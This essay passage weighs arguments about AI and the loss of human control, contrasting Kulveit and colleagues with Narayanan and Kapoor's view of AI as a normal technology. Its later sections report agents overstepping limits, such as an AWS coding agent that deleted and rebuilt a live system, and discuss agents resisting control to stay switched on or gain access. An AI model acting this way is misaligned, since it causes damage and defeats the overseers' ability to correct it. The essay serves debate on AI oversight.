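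The same essay argues that slow change leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Their account includes feedback that speeds up the process, but people also organise, protest and change the law, which could slow or reverse it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems arrive.

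People have already resisted with some success. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI after a strike of almost five months. They had leverage because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. The critics are probably right that people will fight back, but their success may depend on acting while employers and governments still need them.

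### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society will hand over control so easily. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish inventing a new AI method from turning it into products, which is slower, and from organisations learning to use those products, which is slower still. Factories, for example, took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

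Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but even in ordinary jobs it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but Britain's financial firms still fit the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Most had deployed AI agents by 2026, though very few gave them much freedom.

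Their example of Epic's sepsis model also counts against their argument. They cite it to show that complex AI is hard to use safely, but hundreds of hospitals adopted it despite the strict rules that they credit with slowing dangerous uses.

They agree that having a person approve every decision usually fails, because the person either becomes a rubber stamp or makes the product too slow to compete. Organisations have many other ordinary means of control:

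- Auditors can test a system before and during its use.
- A circuit breaker can stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit.
- Engineers can give it access only to the data and tools its task requires.
- Designers can make its actions reversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage such precautions, as they did with driverless cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise closed after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that market forces worked much less well for social media, where it is hard to prove that a company's product caused a particular harm. Wrongly denied insurance claims may be more like social media than cars, since a patient who gets worse without treatment can seldom prove that an algorithm was to blame.

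They also make an exception for concentrated power. If one company's agent controlled almost every consumer device, they write, its mistakes could destroy data on a catastrophic scale before the market punished anyone. They therefore want policymakers to prevent such concentration and make society better at recovering from failures. They leave out military AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of what they say about slow adoption but argues that they understate AI's impact.

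They have since made their position more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform, and that the ability to withstand failures is the most neglected defence. They still disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about where AI is heading, but both groups now think today's institutions will not be enough.

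### What changes when the system is a general-purpose agent?

Unlike a weather model, which only produces forecasts, a general-purpose agent may send emails and move money, so a single mistake can spread from one task to another. Such an agent is also harder to replace. If a hospital loses its bed-assignment software, staff know they have to assign beds by hand, but if it loses an agent that has been ordering supplies, arranging shifts and chasing test results, they may first have to work out what the agent was doing.

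People also have less time to intervene before an agent causes harm, because it acts by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as one reason why agents pose greater risks than other AI systems. An agent could reduce the problem by referring doubtful decisions to a person, but only if it could identify them. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* reports that, in tests of 14 leading models, agents could not identify when they were likely to fail and behaved differently when given the same task again.

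Complacency may weaken oversight further as agents prove useful. Experts interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues described how people lose track of what an agent has done and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed overly broad access permissions, not the AI, and said the outage affected a single service in one region. Either way, tighter permissions would have prevented the outage, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in ordinary precautions.

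A more worrying possibility is an agent that works against the people trying to control it. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an agent could do this without being hostile, because staying switched on or gaining more access could help it finish its task. Not every capable system will behave that way. In a 2026 test by a British government institute, an AI model took harmful actions against people outside the test.

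The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of escaping human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. But it covered evidence published before December 2025, and agents have improved quickly since. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report also found that experts disagree widely about how likely such a loss of control is. The report also considered the slower route, in which people's weakening judgment leaves institutions less able to oversee AI. It called the effects of this on society as a whole "highly speculative" and said that researchers had no good way to measure them.

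Narayanan sees AI research that runs without people as the danger point. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan argued that people do not need to approve every task, as long as they can check and redirect the whole process at enough points. AI that designed and built its own successors could remove those points. Narayanan thinks regulators should focus on that closed loop because it is easier to identify than a vaguely defined superintelligence.
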